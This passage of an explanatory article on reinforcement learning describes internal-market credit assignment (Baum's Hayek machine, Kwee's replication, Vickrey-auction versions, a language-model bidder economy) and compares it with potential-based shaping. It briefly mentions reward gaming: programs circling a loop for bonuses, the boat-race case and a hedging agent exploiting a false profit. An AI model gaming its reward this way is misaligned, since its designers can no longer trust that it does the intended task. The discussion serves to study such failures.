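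These results are the closest evidence here that a learning system will exploit free profit inside its own accounts. Conservation prevents a group of programs from getting richer by passing control among themselves without outside reward. It doesn't constrain the outside reward, so programs that keep circling the three-state loop with bonuses of 2 can still get richer.

### Reported weaknesses

The Hayek machine did less well on other puzzles. It learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube before progress stopped, apparently because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation. Across several runs, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in Rush Hour, a game about freeing a blocked car.

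Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version in 2001. They found it hard to reproduce and wrote that keeping the system stable "still seems to remain an art". When they supplied five rules known to solve the block puzzle, the system copied stacks of 30 within 1,000 attempts. When it had to find its own rules, it typically stopped improving at a height of five.

They had more success with a small maze in which two places looked identical but required opposite moves. The programs could store one bit of memory, and after about 1,000 attempts they had learned to use it to tell the places apart. All the bids settled at 100, the reward for reaching the food. One route included an unnecessary memory step, which Kwee and colleagues attribute to a rule that was too specific. The bids gave little incentive to remove the step, because without discounting or a penalty per move, a longer route to the food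 is worth the same 100.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a later version of the auction, based on Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Researchers have proved that in this version, a Nash equilibrium among the programs produces the best overall policy.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revived Baum's design with language models as the bidders. Each winner still pays the previous one, but money is not strictly conserved, because new bidders can receive starting wealth from outside and all bidders pay rent. A newcomer also bids slightly more than its rivals, so the previous winner can profit from the newcomer's starting money even if neither has helped with the task. This didn't cause the collapse that Baum and Durdanovic had seen, perhaps because rent removes money and the population has a maximum size.

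In its best run on a set of maths problems, the new system's accuracy rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single model without the bidders' restrictions. The new system's average was 43.9 per cent, below the single model's score. Raising the rent, or changing the rewards in either direction, lowered the average to between 39.0 and 41.8 per cent.

### Comparison with potential-based shaping

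| | Potential-based shaping | Reweighted market | Internal market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Transition probabilities and optimal policies | Rewards and possible price paths | Task reward and environment |
| Changed | Reward for each move | Probability of each path | Which program acts and how much credit it gets |
| Needed in advance | A potential that is zero at the end | Asset prices, trading costs and a simulator without arbitrage | Rules for ownership and payment |
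| Profit removed | None that the task already offers | Expected profit from uncertain trades | Profit from payments that create money |

As with the boat race, potential-based shaping couldn't have repaired the hedging agent, because it would have left the bet in the best policy. Reweighting changes the best policy, so the bank has to decide that the profit is false. If shares do keep rising, an agent trained on the reweighted paths misses a real profit.

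The bank also has market prices, which determine what each asset's expected payoff should be. The method adjusts the probabilities until the expected payoffs match those prices, within trading costs. A maze has no market prices for its squares, so to apply the method there, a designer would first have to decide what each square is worth, which means choosing a potential.
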